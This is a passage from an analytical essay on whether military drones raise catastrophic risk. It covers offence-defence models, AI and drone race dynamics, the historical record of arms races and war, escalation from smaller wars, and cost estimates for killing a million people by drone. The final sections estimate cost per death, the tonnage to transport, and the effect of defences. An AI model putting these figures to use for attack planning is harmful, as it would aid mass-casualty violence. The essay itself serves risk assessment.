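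Even the claim that drones make attacking easier is uncertain. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues argue in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that researchers have largely assumed, and seldom tested, that new technologies favour the attacker. They add that most research on the balance between offence and defence concerns land warfare, so it offers little help with aerial weapons.

Researchers also disagree about whether an advantage for the attacker would be bad. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that choose how much to arm and then whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. As attacking gets easier, their welfare falls and then rises. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite another argument, by James Fearon, that easy attacks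 make the result of a war less predictable, which may deter a cautious leader from starting one. But in a crisis, a cautious leader could instead decide to attack if he most feared being attacked first.

### What happens when both sides add drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between offence and defence can change when both sides buy more of the same weapon, though people often speak of it as a fixed property of the weapon. This matters for drones because armies can expand their drone fleets so quickly.

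In one model of an invasion, a border has ten crossings, each with room for at most one division from either side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a crossing to break through. If each side has one division, the defender has a tenth of a division at each crossing. The attacker sends its whole division to a single crossing, loses 0.2 of it and gets 0.8 through. With two divisions a side, 1.2 get through, and with three it is still 1.2. With four, only 0.8 get through. With five, none do, because the attacker can't fit more than one division into a crossing and the defender now has half a division at each.

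Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. As both sides' forces grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit gaps the defender has left, and the defender benefits later because it has filled them. The pattern follows if four conditions are met: attacks on a fully defended point fail, a defender with enough forces can fully defend every point, the defender has gaps at some lower level of forces, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

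Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions. Suppose that each interceptor stops the missile it aims at 90% of the time, and that the defender has one interceptor for every missile. On average, ten missiles then produce one hit and a hundred produce ten, so if both sides double their stocks, the number of hits doubles. To reverse this, the defender would need so many interceptors that no missile could get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

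A swarm that attacks a warship looks much like a missile salvo, but a defending swarm has some advantages over interceptor missiles. Its drones can hover over the ship, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider it more plausible that defenders could eventually fill the airspace around a target with drones than with interceptor missiles. They expect larger swarms to help attackers at first, and think it "plausible but far from certain" that still larger ones would help defenders. Their analysis was speculative in 2019, since the military swarms they knew of did not carry munitions. It also covers only defence by other drones, so it is less applicable if defenders rely mainly on guns or jammers.

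A fleet is an easy case for the defender because everything it must defend is in one place. In the invasion example, it took five divisions to hold ten crossings, and it would take fifty to hold a hundred. A country has thousands of places an enemy might attack, including power stations, barracks and apartment blocks, and the defender would have to fill the air over all of them with drones. So the level at which more drones begin to help the defender could be far beyond what states can afford, even if they can reach it for a single ship.

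Comparing equal numbers of drones and interceptors also makes the defence look stronger than it is if interceptors cost more than the drones they stop. Suppose they cost five times as much. For the price of 100 drones, the defender can buy only 20 interceptors. If each interceptor stops one drone 90% of the time, 82 drones get through, compared with 10 if the defender had 100 interceptors. A cheap interceptor that can attack again after a miss would do much better, so the price of defence may matter more than any further improvement in the attacking drone.

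Adding weapons can also have sudden effects. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) explains the effect of cheap mass partly through two families of combat equations: Lanchester's laws, and the salvo equations that Wayne Hughes devised for naval warfare. Lanchester's best-known law says that fighting strength grows with the square of numbers, so an army with twice as many weapons can match an enemy whose weapons are four times as good. That law suits weapons that fire repeatedly. The salvo equations are a better fit for attack drones, which explode the first time they hit something. If a defender can stop 80 drones in one attack, then 100 attackers score 20 hits, but 200 score 120. A modest increase in the size of a swarm can thus turn a minor attack into a disaster for the defender. Equally, the 100 attackers would score no hits if the defender had secretly added 20 interceptors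 and each stopped one drone.

Neither side is likely to know exactly where such a threshold lies, which makes miscalculation easier and gives both a reason to buy more than they need. A runaway build-up wouldn't necessarily cause more deaths per attack. That depends on whether it has outgrown defenders' ability to fill the gaps, and no army has fought with swarms large enough to find out.

### The race to the precipice

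*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race could make competitors reckless, using teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

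A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can finish first only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. It compares two payoffs:

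Overtake the leader: s − D

Let the leader win: s(1 − e)

The follower gains by overtaking if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader therefore cannot be safer than D/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. At that level, the follower gains nothing by cutting its own safety further, so neither side does. The chance of disaster is 1 − D/e if D is less than e. If D is at least e, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken, and the chance is zero.

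With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the probability falls to 40%. Neither team wants these outcomes. In the first case, both teams might start near complete safety. The follower would cut safety a little to get ahead, and the leader would cut a little to retake the lead. This would continue until the follower had no safety left to cut and the leader had only 0.3.

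Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster across all possible leads. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, it is 67%. If capabilities are drawn between 0 and 3, so that skill counts for more than cutting corners, it falls to about 30%. Surprisingly, teams with capabilities between 0 and 1 are safer when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Their chance of disaster is then 50%, because neither can tell when it is close enough to overtake the other. This can be reconciled with the worry that governments race because they cannot see how good a rival's software is. Military planners often assume the worst about what they cannot see, which the teams in the model never do.

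### Drones have many winners, and most faults hurt the user

*AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the model applies to any technology where the first to develop it gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and developers can go faster by relaxing their precautions. The first condition hardly holds for drones. A state that fields a good attack drone a year after its rival still benefits from having it. It may lose battles in that year, and a few months can matter a great deal to Ukraine or Russia, but there is no point at which one side has won the race and the other can stop trying.

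In the model, a smaller prize for coming first has the same effect as lower enmity, because e measures everything the follower loses when the leader succeeds. Two states may hate each other and still lose little by being second with a particular drone. If e is 0.3 or less, a lead of 0.3 is enough for complete safety. But a drone race has hundreds of small prizes instead of one large one, and states could skip a test with each new drone.

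The assumption that a disaster hurts everyone equally is even harder to apply to drones. A drone that can't tell a tank from a tractor wastes its warhead, and one that attacks its own side kills the soldiers it was supposed to protect. Russia's failed test in Syria hurt only the Russian army, which was left with a useless vehicle. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a page on the forum LessWrong, made the same objection to the original model, arguing that a system needs some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world at all.

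Suppose that most of the damage from a failure of the leader's weapon falls on the leader, so the follower gets 0.5 instead of 0. If the leader's safety is s and the enmity between them is e, letting the leader win is now worth s(1 − e) + 0.5(1 − s) to the follower. The highest safety the leader can maintain becomes (D + 0.5)/(e + 0.5), where D is its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, that is about 0.53, so the chance of failure falls from 70% to 47%. The risk falls because the follower is more willing to hold back and let its rival make the mistake. But 47% is still high, so failures that mostly harm the leader weaken the pressure to reduce safety without removing it. This version also assumes that only a weapon fails, which a country can survive.

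Making safety measures slow development less has a similar effect. If complete safety reduced speed by only half as much as in the original model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 could choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. For drones, this would mean test ranges and simulations that find faults in days instead of months. These measures are easier to adopt than a treaty because they don't require a rival's agreement.

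Two kinds of drone fault are closer to the original model because they harm people other than the drone's owner. The first is a fault that leads a drone to kill civilians. If the Ukrainian account of the V2U's attack on a market is right, the attack killed other people while the Russian army lost a few drones, so Russia had little reason of its own to fix the fault. This is worse than the model, in which every team at least wants to avoid a disaster. The second is a fault that leads a drone to attack a nuclear power's forces by mistake. Both sides could lose everything, so the original formula, which assumes a shared disaster, describes the incentives fairly well, as long as fielding the drone early is valuable enough for a government to take the risk.

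In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by arming whatever its rival does, so both arm and both end up worse off than if neither had armed. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers restraint as long as its rival is restrained too, and arms only because it expects the rival to arm. Katzke and Futerman argue that states would prefer mutual restraint on superintelligence because even the winner of a race would risk war with its rivals and loss of control over the AI it had built.

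The argument that an arms race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, assumes that the technology would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Drones themselves don't fit this assumption. Proponents of the argument acknowledge that other states can keep up if capability improves gradually. A state wants attack drones whether or not its neighbour has them, so buying them is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. For a state at war, it isn't a dilemma at all. Letting software choose targets may be different. American officers who want to keep people in the loop would stop doing so mainly because they thought an enemy had. If enemy officers feel the same way, the two sides face a trust dilemma about autonomy even while they compete in numbers of drones.

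A trust dilemma is easier to escape, but only if each side can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could do this for superintelligence, because such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. Drones would be much harder to check, because hobby shops and farms use many of the same parts, and a software update can let a drone that used to wait for orders attack without them. Two governments that both prefer to keep people in charge of attacks might still stop doing so, because neither could prove to the other that it had kept its word.

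## How past arms races ended

Richardson's equations cannot show how often arms races end in war. Political scientists have tried to find out by tallying past cases, but they have disagreed for decades about which cases to include.

### From 82% to 25%

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, compared 99 serious disputes between major powers, in which at least one side threatened or used force. He estimated how fast each country's military spending was growing before the dispute by fitting a smooth curve to it, then multiplied the two growth rates. He took a high product as a sign that both countries had been arming quickly, and counted these cases as arms races. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82%) escalated to war, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%).

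The link between arms races and war is probably much weaker than Wallace found. Miller (2025), a political scientist, explains that most of Wallace's support came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into pairs of countries. A war between two powers and three others would count as six cases. He even included the Soviet Union and Japan, which went to war in 1945, when the Second World War was already years old. His index could also count a one-sided build-up as a race because it multiplied the two countries' growth rates, and 25% and 4% give the same product as 10% and 10%. He never published the index, so nobody could check how often this had happened.

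Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, re-tested the claim on major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. He kept each dispute whole instead of splitting it into pairs, and he counted a race only if both countries' spending had grown faster than a set threshold. Just 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a race became wars, or 25%, compared with 10 of the other 74, or 14%. (Miller's version of the table gives 3 of 13 and 9 of 73, but he seems to have swapped its rows and columns, because only the first set of figures matches the percentages Diehl reports.)

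Diehl saw no apparent relationship between arms races and war, and noted that almost 77% of the wars in his sample did not follow a race. But 86% of the disputes didn't either, so most wars would have started without a race whether or not races are dangerous. His sample is also too small to rule out a link. Of the 12 disputes that did follow a race, three became wars. There would be about a one in five chance of three or more wars if races made no difference, and three would be the most likely number if races nearly doubled the risk.

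The share of arms races found to end in war depends heavily on how a race is defined. Mike Horn used the same data as Wallace and a definition similar to Diehl's, and found that up to 9 of 15 six-year races and up to 6 of 13 twelve-year races ended in war. These figures come from Monotonous Menagerie's *Literature Review* (2011), a blog post that reproduces a summary by the political scientist James Morrow.

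Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by applying Diehl's and Horn's definitions to several sets of disputes. With Diehl's definition and a larger set, 14 of 53 disputes that followed a race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of 204 others (8%). If races made no difference, about 6 of the 53 would have become wars, and chance would produce a gap this large about three times in 10,000. Sample found a positive link between races and war whichever definition and set she used, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars hardly changed the result.

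She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. This supports a link between arms races and war only if countries that had not been racing were less likely to go to war over the same period.

All these studies start from disputes, so they miss any race that frightened both governments into avoiding one. If 80 of 100 races had this effect and 5 of the other 20 led to war, a researcher who looked only at disputes would report a 25% chance of war, when the chance across all 100 races was 5%.

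Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by listing arms races before checking what followed them. Their list covered races from 1816 to 1993 between "strategic rivals", states that see each other as threatening competitors. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, and saw no sign that they deterred either. This is the most relevant of these results for the United States and China, which are already rivals.

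Miller's newer data also cover strategic rivals, though he warns that he is still adjusting his measure of a build-up. Of 95 confrontations that followed a mutual build-up, 20 became wars (21%), compared with 180 of 2,229 others (8%). Most confrontations after a build-up therefore stopped short of war, and nine in ten wars had no mutual build-up before them. Even if build-ups caused the whole difference in rates, they would account for only about 12 of the 200 wars. Miller counts pairs of countries, so large wars appear more than once. He also counts any conflict with at least 1,000 deaths as a war, while a catastrophe would involve at least a million.

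### Do races cause wars?

Governments that expect a war prepare for it, so the same quarrel could lead first to an arms race and then to a war, without the race causing the war.

This could produce figures much like Sample's. Suppose there are 50 disputes between bitter enemies, of which 30% become wars, and 200 between milder rivals, of which 5% do. Arming does not change either rate, but a race precedes 40 of the bitter disputes and only 10 of the mild ones. Then 25% of the disputes that follow a race become wars, and about 6% of the others. A researcher who could not measure how much the countries hated each other would conclude that races quadruple the risk.

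Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, wanted researchers to follow Sample's study by investigating whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for hostility between rivals by modelling separately how disputes begin and how they become wars. They still found the link, but no statistical model can fully correct for hostility that nobody has measured.

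In *Anticipating War?* (2016), Sample accepts that states anticipate war but argues that this matters little, at least for wars over territory. In her account, states make their final preparations only after relations have gradually worsened, and arms build-ups are one of the policies that make a territorial dispute likely to end in war. If she is right, a race would be more dangerous where the two sides also dispute territory, as China and the United States' partners do over Taiwan and the South China Sea.

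Great powers have also had very few arms races with each other. Diehl's 25% is based on three wars, so two more would have raised it to 42% and two fewer would have lowered it to 8%. Most of the evidence comes from before 1945, when no government had to fear nuclear retaliation.

A drone race is even harder to compare with past arms races because Wallace, Diehl and Horn all identified races by total military spending. Autonomous systems take up so little of the US defence budget that doubling their funding would barely change the total, so a drone race might not count as an arms race by these measures. The statistics give a reason to worry about rivals who arm against each other, but they cannot show how much drones would add to the danger.

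### Battleships, missiles and machine guns

In a 1987 essay in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) newsletter, the political scientist Samuel Huntington asked when arms races lead to war and when they take its place. Individual cases are more useful than averages here because they show how a race affected what governments did.

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, wanted it to be so strong that Britain would not risk fighting it, but Britain built more ships in response. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, and so gave Germany a chance to catch up. A panic over German shipbuilding in 1909 led Britain to order eight big warships, twice as many as some of its ministers had wanted. By 1912 Germany was giving priority to its army, and Britain had largely won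 the race.

War began in the Balkans two years later. Fear of the German fleet had brought Britain closer to France and Russia, so the naval race probably helped make the war larger, though it did not start it. The fleets fought only one full-scale battle, at Jutland in 1916, in which about 8,600 sailors died. The whole war killed around nine million soldiers, and the British navy's blockade contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths in Germany. A drone race could likewise do more harm through the alliances and suspicions it creates than through the drones themselves.

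The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and never went to war with each other. They began to reduce their arsenals by treaty in the late 1980s, and the race ended when the Soviet Union collapsed. Their race is the best example of one that took the place of a war. The usual explanation for why they avoided war is that each side knew the other could destroy it even after suffering a first strike.

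The Cold War nuclear arms race could have ended differently many times. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), a paper on how smaller wars could lead to catastrophe, reports that US early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. It also describes how nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base were rushed onto alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could physically have launched them without authorisation.

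The false alarms might show that war was always close, or that the procedures for checking alarms worked 1,152 times, and one peaceful outcome is not enough evidence to tell which. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the two countries would have had about a two-in-three chance of avoiding it for forty years. The people who assessed these alarms had at least minutes, and leaders in most political crises had hours or days. Autonomous weapons that respond to each other could leave people much less time.

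Machine guns are a closer match for drones, because they were cheap enough for every army to buy and were meant to replace soldiers. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives the example of Richard Gatling, who invented his hand-cranked gun during the American Civil War. Gatling later wrote that he had hoped one man with the gun could do the work of a hundred, so that armies would shrink and fewer men would die of wounds and disease. Armies grew instead, and by the First World War they were sending infantry against automatic machine guns. More than 19,000 British soldiers died on the first day of the Somme in 1916.

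Artillery killed more soldiers than machine guns did in the First World War, and conscription and railways made the huge armies possible. Gatling wrongly assumed that governments would use a more efficient weapon to do the same amount of fighting with fewer men. People who expect drones to spare soldiers make a similar assumption. Drones may spare the soldiers who no longer have to approach the enemy, but the total death toll also depends on how many wars governments start and how long they can keep fighting.

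The machine gun also shows the danger of relying on weapons that favour defence to prevent war. It helped defenders far more than attackers, yet in 1914 many generals expected quick victories from attacking. Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence is easier, but this depends on governments knowing that it is easier. Even if drones make invasion harder, that will prevent a war only if the potential invader believes it.

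### Why Sarah Kreps doubts the apocalypse

Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor and former US Air Force officer, used to expect the worst from drones, nuclear weapons and AI. In *Why AI and Drones Won't Bring the Apocalypse*, an interview with Zachary Karabell for The Progress Network, she says she changed her mind after she reviewed past predictions of doom, including her own, and found that none had come true. In 2013 and 2014 she had written that people would use drones for assassinations outside war, but she says she cannot think of a case where this has happened.

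She offers several explanations. Warnings mobilise resistance, which slows a technology down. New technologies also spread more slowly than people expect, and the biggest change often comes early. She thinks arming the American Predator drone in the early 2000s mattered more than any drone development since. People who want to kill usually have easier ways to do it, and perhaps not many people want to.

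Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Attackers used explosive drones against Venezuela's president in 2018 and Iraq's prime minister in 2021, although both men survived. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. The claim that there are easier ways to kill applies better to a lone murderer than to an army, since Ukraine and Russia have found that a drone is often the easiest way to kill a soldier. Her argument still has some force against the fear of mass killing by drones, because states have other means of doing that, but it has less against the fear of escalation.

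A record of failed predictions is also limited evidence about a disaster that would happen only once. Kreps acknowledges that confident optimism is dangerous too, citing Norman Angell, who argued shortly before the First World War that trade had removed any incentive for it. If warnings helped prevent earlier disasters, that is a reason to keep giving them. Kreps mainly objects to warnings that predict disaster by a certain date, because people stop listening once the date has passed, which makes it harder to build a coalition for sensible rules.

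Karabell asked her whether the agreements on nuclear and biological weapons could be a model for drones. She doubts it. Armies may have given up chemical and biological weapons largely because they were not very useful. In 1915, for example, gas blew back into the faces of the soldiers who had released it. Nuclear weapons were useful even if nobody fired them, so governments would not agree to give them up, but their destructiveness deterred anyone from using them. Drones are also useful, but they do too little damage to deter anyone from using them. It would also be hard to check whether a state had complied with a ban.

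The history of biological weapons supports her point about checking. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them and then secretly ran a very large programme. According to Kreps, the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement to limit exports, worked fairly well against large armed drones but encouraged manufacturers to develop smaller ones that fell below its limits.

Kreps doubts that drones can be controlled but does not expect them to cause a catastrophe. Both views rest on the fact that a single drone does little damage, which makes it tempting to use but unlikely to end the world. This reasoning holds for one drone, but it does not show what a million drones could do or how a government might respond to them.

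Another objection to taking comfort from nuclear restraint is that it depended on conditions drones do not share. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which require large, expensive plants that inspectors can watch. Only nine states have such bombs, so only a few leaders have had to show restraint. Even then, the false alarms and the missiles at Malmstrom suggest that they needed some luck. Drones use parts from ordinary electronics, and dozens of states and many armed groups own them. This is a good reason to expect drones to spread and people to use them, but it is not evidence that they would kill millions. The materials for a nuclear bomb are scarce because only a few substances can sustain the chain reaction that makes the bomb so destructive.

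### From a small war to a great-power war

Most wars that involve drones will probably not begin between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues therefore ask how a smaller war, including a civil war or a war fought through proxies, could lead to one between great powers. They set out the most direct way as a chain of multiplied terms:

great-power wars = rate of smaller wars × share in which great powers back opposite sides × share of those that create pressure to escalate × (1 − share of those that leaders defuse)

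They present this as a probability given that a smaller war has occurred, but it includes the rate of smaller wars, so it is easier to read as the expected number of great-power wars each year. They give no numbers. Suppose that five smaller wars begin each year, great powers back opposite sides in 10% of them, 10% of those create serious pressure to escalate, and leaders defuse 95% of those crises. The result is 0.0025, or one great-power war in 400 years. Small changes at each step can change this result a lot. If the two 10% figures rose to 15% and leaders defused only 90% of the crises, it would be one in about 90 years.

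But the steps may change together. Kempkey and colleagues note that great powers use proxies partly to avoid fighting each other, so deeper involvement could come with stronger safeguards against escalation. If involvement rose by half and the share that created pressure to escalate fell by a third, the risk would stay the same. Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, but a wider confrontation came only when it invaded openly in 2022.

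The Cold War is the main evidence for how this chain of escalation works. Kempkey and colleagues count dozens of proxy wars, none of which escalated to a war between great powers. They attribute this to leaders who defused constant danger, since some of the earlier steps toward such a war often happened. For example, the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours led the United States to raise its nuclear alert. A great power's commitment to defend an ally failed to stop an adversary from escalating in 41% of 58 cases.

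Their count of zero holds only for wars between the two superpowers. Chinese and American armies fought each other in Korea for more than two and a half years, and by most definitions China was already a great power. Even a true zero would be weaker evidence than it seems. If there had been 40 proxy wars, each with a 5% chance of escalating, there would still have been about a 13% chance that none did.

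A drone race fits better into their second model, in which smaller wars make the whole world more dangerous without growing into a great-power war themselves. The model multiplies the ordinary rate of crises between great powers, and the share of those crises that become wars, by a number greater than 1 if smaller wars are destabilising. Smaller wars might be destabilising because they give states a place to test weapons and give rivals a reason to copy them. Kempkey and colleagues point to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, which share battlefield lessons and help each other build drones. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory.

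They conclude that smaller wars will probably intensify arms races, but that the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war is "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". They are more confident that the risk will rise than about how much it will rise. Arms races are most dangerous between existing rivals, such as the United States and China. However, drones may favour defence, and much of the current build-up may be ordinary modernisation.

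This is a reasonable judgement, given how little the historical statistics can show about drones. It depends heavily on whether leaders can still defuse crises as well as they did in the Cold War. Kempkey and colleagues attribute that success to established channels between the two governments, having hours rather than seconds to make decisions, some distance between the great powers and their proxies, and a shared understanding of what might provoke a nuclear response. Autonomous weapons mainly threaten to reduce the time for decisions and the distance from proxies. For example, a drone that one great power has supplied to an ally might attack another great power's ship by mistake. The governments could still talk, but they would have to do so before their weapons responded.

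## Could drones alone kill on a catastrophic scale?

An attack drone seldom kills more than a few people, so drones could cause a catastrophe by themselves only in enormous numbers. In the first estimates, that many drones seemed too expensive. But armies now buy attack drones by the million, so any argument that mass killing by drone is unlikely has to depend on other obstacles, such as the drones' short range and the lack of a motive.

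### The first estimates

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Turchin calculated how many drones it would take to kill everyone. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion and assumed that each drone would kill one person and destroy itself. Small drones with cameras then cost $30 or more on Alibaba, and at $30 each, 10 billion would cost $300 billion. He called this model oversimplified because it leaves out defences, delivery and motive.

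He thought a superpower would spend at most about $100 billion on such a weapon. The price would therefore have to fall to $10 a drone if every drone worked, and perhaps below $1 to allow for practical difficulties. He considered this possible. One rule of thumb is that making a thousand times as many of something cuts the unit cost to a seventh, which would bring a $10 drone below $1.50.

The $30 was the price of a toy, though. A small Ukrainian attack drone costs around $400, according to Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost*, and 10 billion of those would cost $4 trillion, or forty times Turchin's limit. But he was asking about human extinction. A catastrophe of one million deaths would need only one ten-thousandth as many drones, which would cost $30 million by his formula. The high cost of causing extinction with drones therefore doesn't rule out smaller catastrophes. Turchin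 put the chance of extinction by drones at about 1%, without deriving the figure, and thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons.

Maas and colleagues used the threshold of a million deaths and still concluded that swarms were not a near-term global risk, partly because nobody was making enough drones. They cited a 2019 estimate by Jane's, a defence information company, that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The civilian market was around 5 million drones in 2020, and they accepted that attacks on a catastrophic scale could become possible if all the civilian factories switched to making weapons.

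The war in Ukraine has since caused much of that switch. In 2024 Ukraine said it could build 4 million drones a year, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine gives the US a sweet deal with one dead Russian soldier* (2024). At that rate, building 2,000 would take less than five hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since Jane's was probably counting larger and more expensive aircraft. Even so, production no longer limits drones in the way Maas and colleagues described, and they had warned that a motivated state might change this quickly.

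Their other economic argument was about cost. Anthony Aguirre had estimated that a small autonomous drone designed to kill people might cost $100 to mass-produce. He doubled this to pay for delivery and assumed that half the drones would fail, which gives $400 a death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. Founders Pledge cites the estimate as "below $400", but his calculation gives exactly $400. All three inputs are guesses, and nobody was selling such a weapon.

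### Where the $1,000 figure comes from

Founders Pledge compares Aguirre's estimate with the war in Ukraine, where it says drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. This figure comes from the Ukrainian armed forces. *Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia* (Reuters, 2026) cites data from Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, in which the average cost of killing a Russian soldier over the past year was around $918. Reuters could not verify this. Three months earlier, Brovdi had told The Economist that the cost was $878 "in matériel", according to *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says* (Mazurenko, 2026).

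This count probably includes wounded soldiers as well as dead ones. Reuters gives Brovdi's total for the first five months of 2026 as more than 50,900 killed. But the total in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians* (2026) covers a full year that includes those months. If the drones had killed 50,900 soldiers in those five months and wounded as many, those months alone would account for about the whole year's total. More likely, both figures include the wounded. The Ukrainian scheme that rewards drone units gives them points for incapacitating soldiers as well as for killing them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If half the soldiers in Brovdi's count survived, each death cost about $1,800.

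The figure also leaves out most of the cost of flying the drones. Brovdi's units flew 1.7 million sorties in the year, or about 17 for each soldier killed or wounded. At $918 per soldier, the year's 102,000 casualties would have cost $94 million, or $55 a sortie, which is less than a seventh of the price of a $400 drone. Many drones come back, and many sorties are for reconnaissance or against vehicles, so Brovdi's staff must be counting only a small share of the total as the cost of killing or wounding soldiers.

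If the force's crews total 20,000 people who each cost $20,000 a year, their pay and upkeep would add about $3,900 per casualty, four times the cost of the equipment.

Other cost figures are higher. In 2024 the commander of one Ukrainian drone unit said it could carry out 5,000 lethal strikes for $100 million, or $20,000 each. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $880M Drone Line has turned Russian movement on frontline into death* describes a programme that began with $880 million, put 1,000 crews on the front and killed 30,000 soldiers in one winter. Dividing the $880 million by those deaths gives about $29,000 per death. That is too high, because the money paid for more than one season and the crews also struck other targets, but it includes many costs that Brovdi's figure leaves out.

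It is therefore hard to say how fast the cost is falling. *Scaling to autonomous war drones*, a newsletter essay, extrapolates from an estimate of $1,650 in 2024 to $270–400 by 2030, but calls this an aggressive scenario that Russian countermeasures may disrupt. The two estimates for 2024 differ by a factor of twelve, so they cannot be measures of the same thing, and the trend depends on which one is used as the starting point. Brovdi's figure rose slightly between March and June 2026.

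At $1,000 a death, one million deaths would cost $1 billion. A rougher calculation that doesn't rely on Brovdi gives $2 billion. Choussat (2026), an essay in the newsletter AI Frontiers on drones as weapons of mass destruction, puts the price of a drone at $500 and says that three in four never reach their targets. If each drone that arrives kills one person, each death costs $2,000.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost per death | Cost of one million deaths | Main weakness |
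|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin, price of a toy drone in 2018 | $30 | $30 million | Every drone works and delivery is free |
| Aguirre, future mass-produced drone | $400 | $400 million | Nobody sells the drone |
| Brovdi, Ukrainian front, 2026 | $918 | $918 million | Equipment only, and probably counts the wounded |
| $500 drone, three in four fail | $2,000 | $2 billion | Assumes one death per arrival |
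| Ukrainian unit commander, 2024 | $20,000 | $20 billion | One unit's figures |

A large state could afford even the highest of these totals, and most governments could afford $2 billion, so cost no longer rules out a catastrophe caused by drones. But all the estimates except Turchin's and Aguirre's are for soldiers a few kilometres from the enemy, and most of the world's population lives farther than that from an enemy army.

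### Getting there and getting through

Cheap drones do not fly far. Turchin gives a range of one or two kilometres for the small drones of 2018. Ukraine's fly further, but someone still has to bring them near the front. Long-range drones cost much more. The Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, can fly 2,000 kilometres and costs around $35,000, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*. Fewer than one in ten hit their target, so each hit costs more than $350,000. If each hit killed one person, killing a million people would cost over $350 billion. If each hit killed ten, it would still cost over $35 billion.

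An attacker could instead carry short-range drones to where the victims are. If three in four failed, it would need 4 million drones to kill a million people. Turchin gives the weight of the Switchblade, a small American attack drone, as 2.7 kilograms. At that weight, 4 million drones would weigh about 11,000 tonnes. Navies and shipping companies move far more than that, so weight alone would not prevent such an attack. But the attacker would have to bring the drones within reach of cities in several regions of the world before the first attack put every other country on alert. A state at war might manage this against one neighbour. Maas and colleagues doubt that a terrorist group could prepare anything on this scale without being noticed.

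Defences greatly change these estimates. If they stopped nine in ten of the drones that would otherwise have arrived, the cost per death would rise from $2,000 to $20,000, and the attacker would need 40 million drones, or ten years of the output Ukraine claimed in 2024. If they stopped 99 in 100, the attacker would need 400 million.

No country can defend all its people that well. Turchin points out that lasers are expensive and need a clear line of sight, guns have a short range, and a swarm could get through nets by attacking repeatedly. He concludes that only a small number of people can be protected well, and only for a short time. Jamming has stopped more drones in Ukraine than anything else, according to Choussat, but it does little against a drone that needs neither a pilot nor satellite navigation. Price is also a problem. Defence Blog gives about $5,000 for one new Ukrainian interceptor,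 twelve times the price of a small attack drone, although the Ukrainian air force presumably bought it to stop larger ones.

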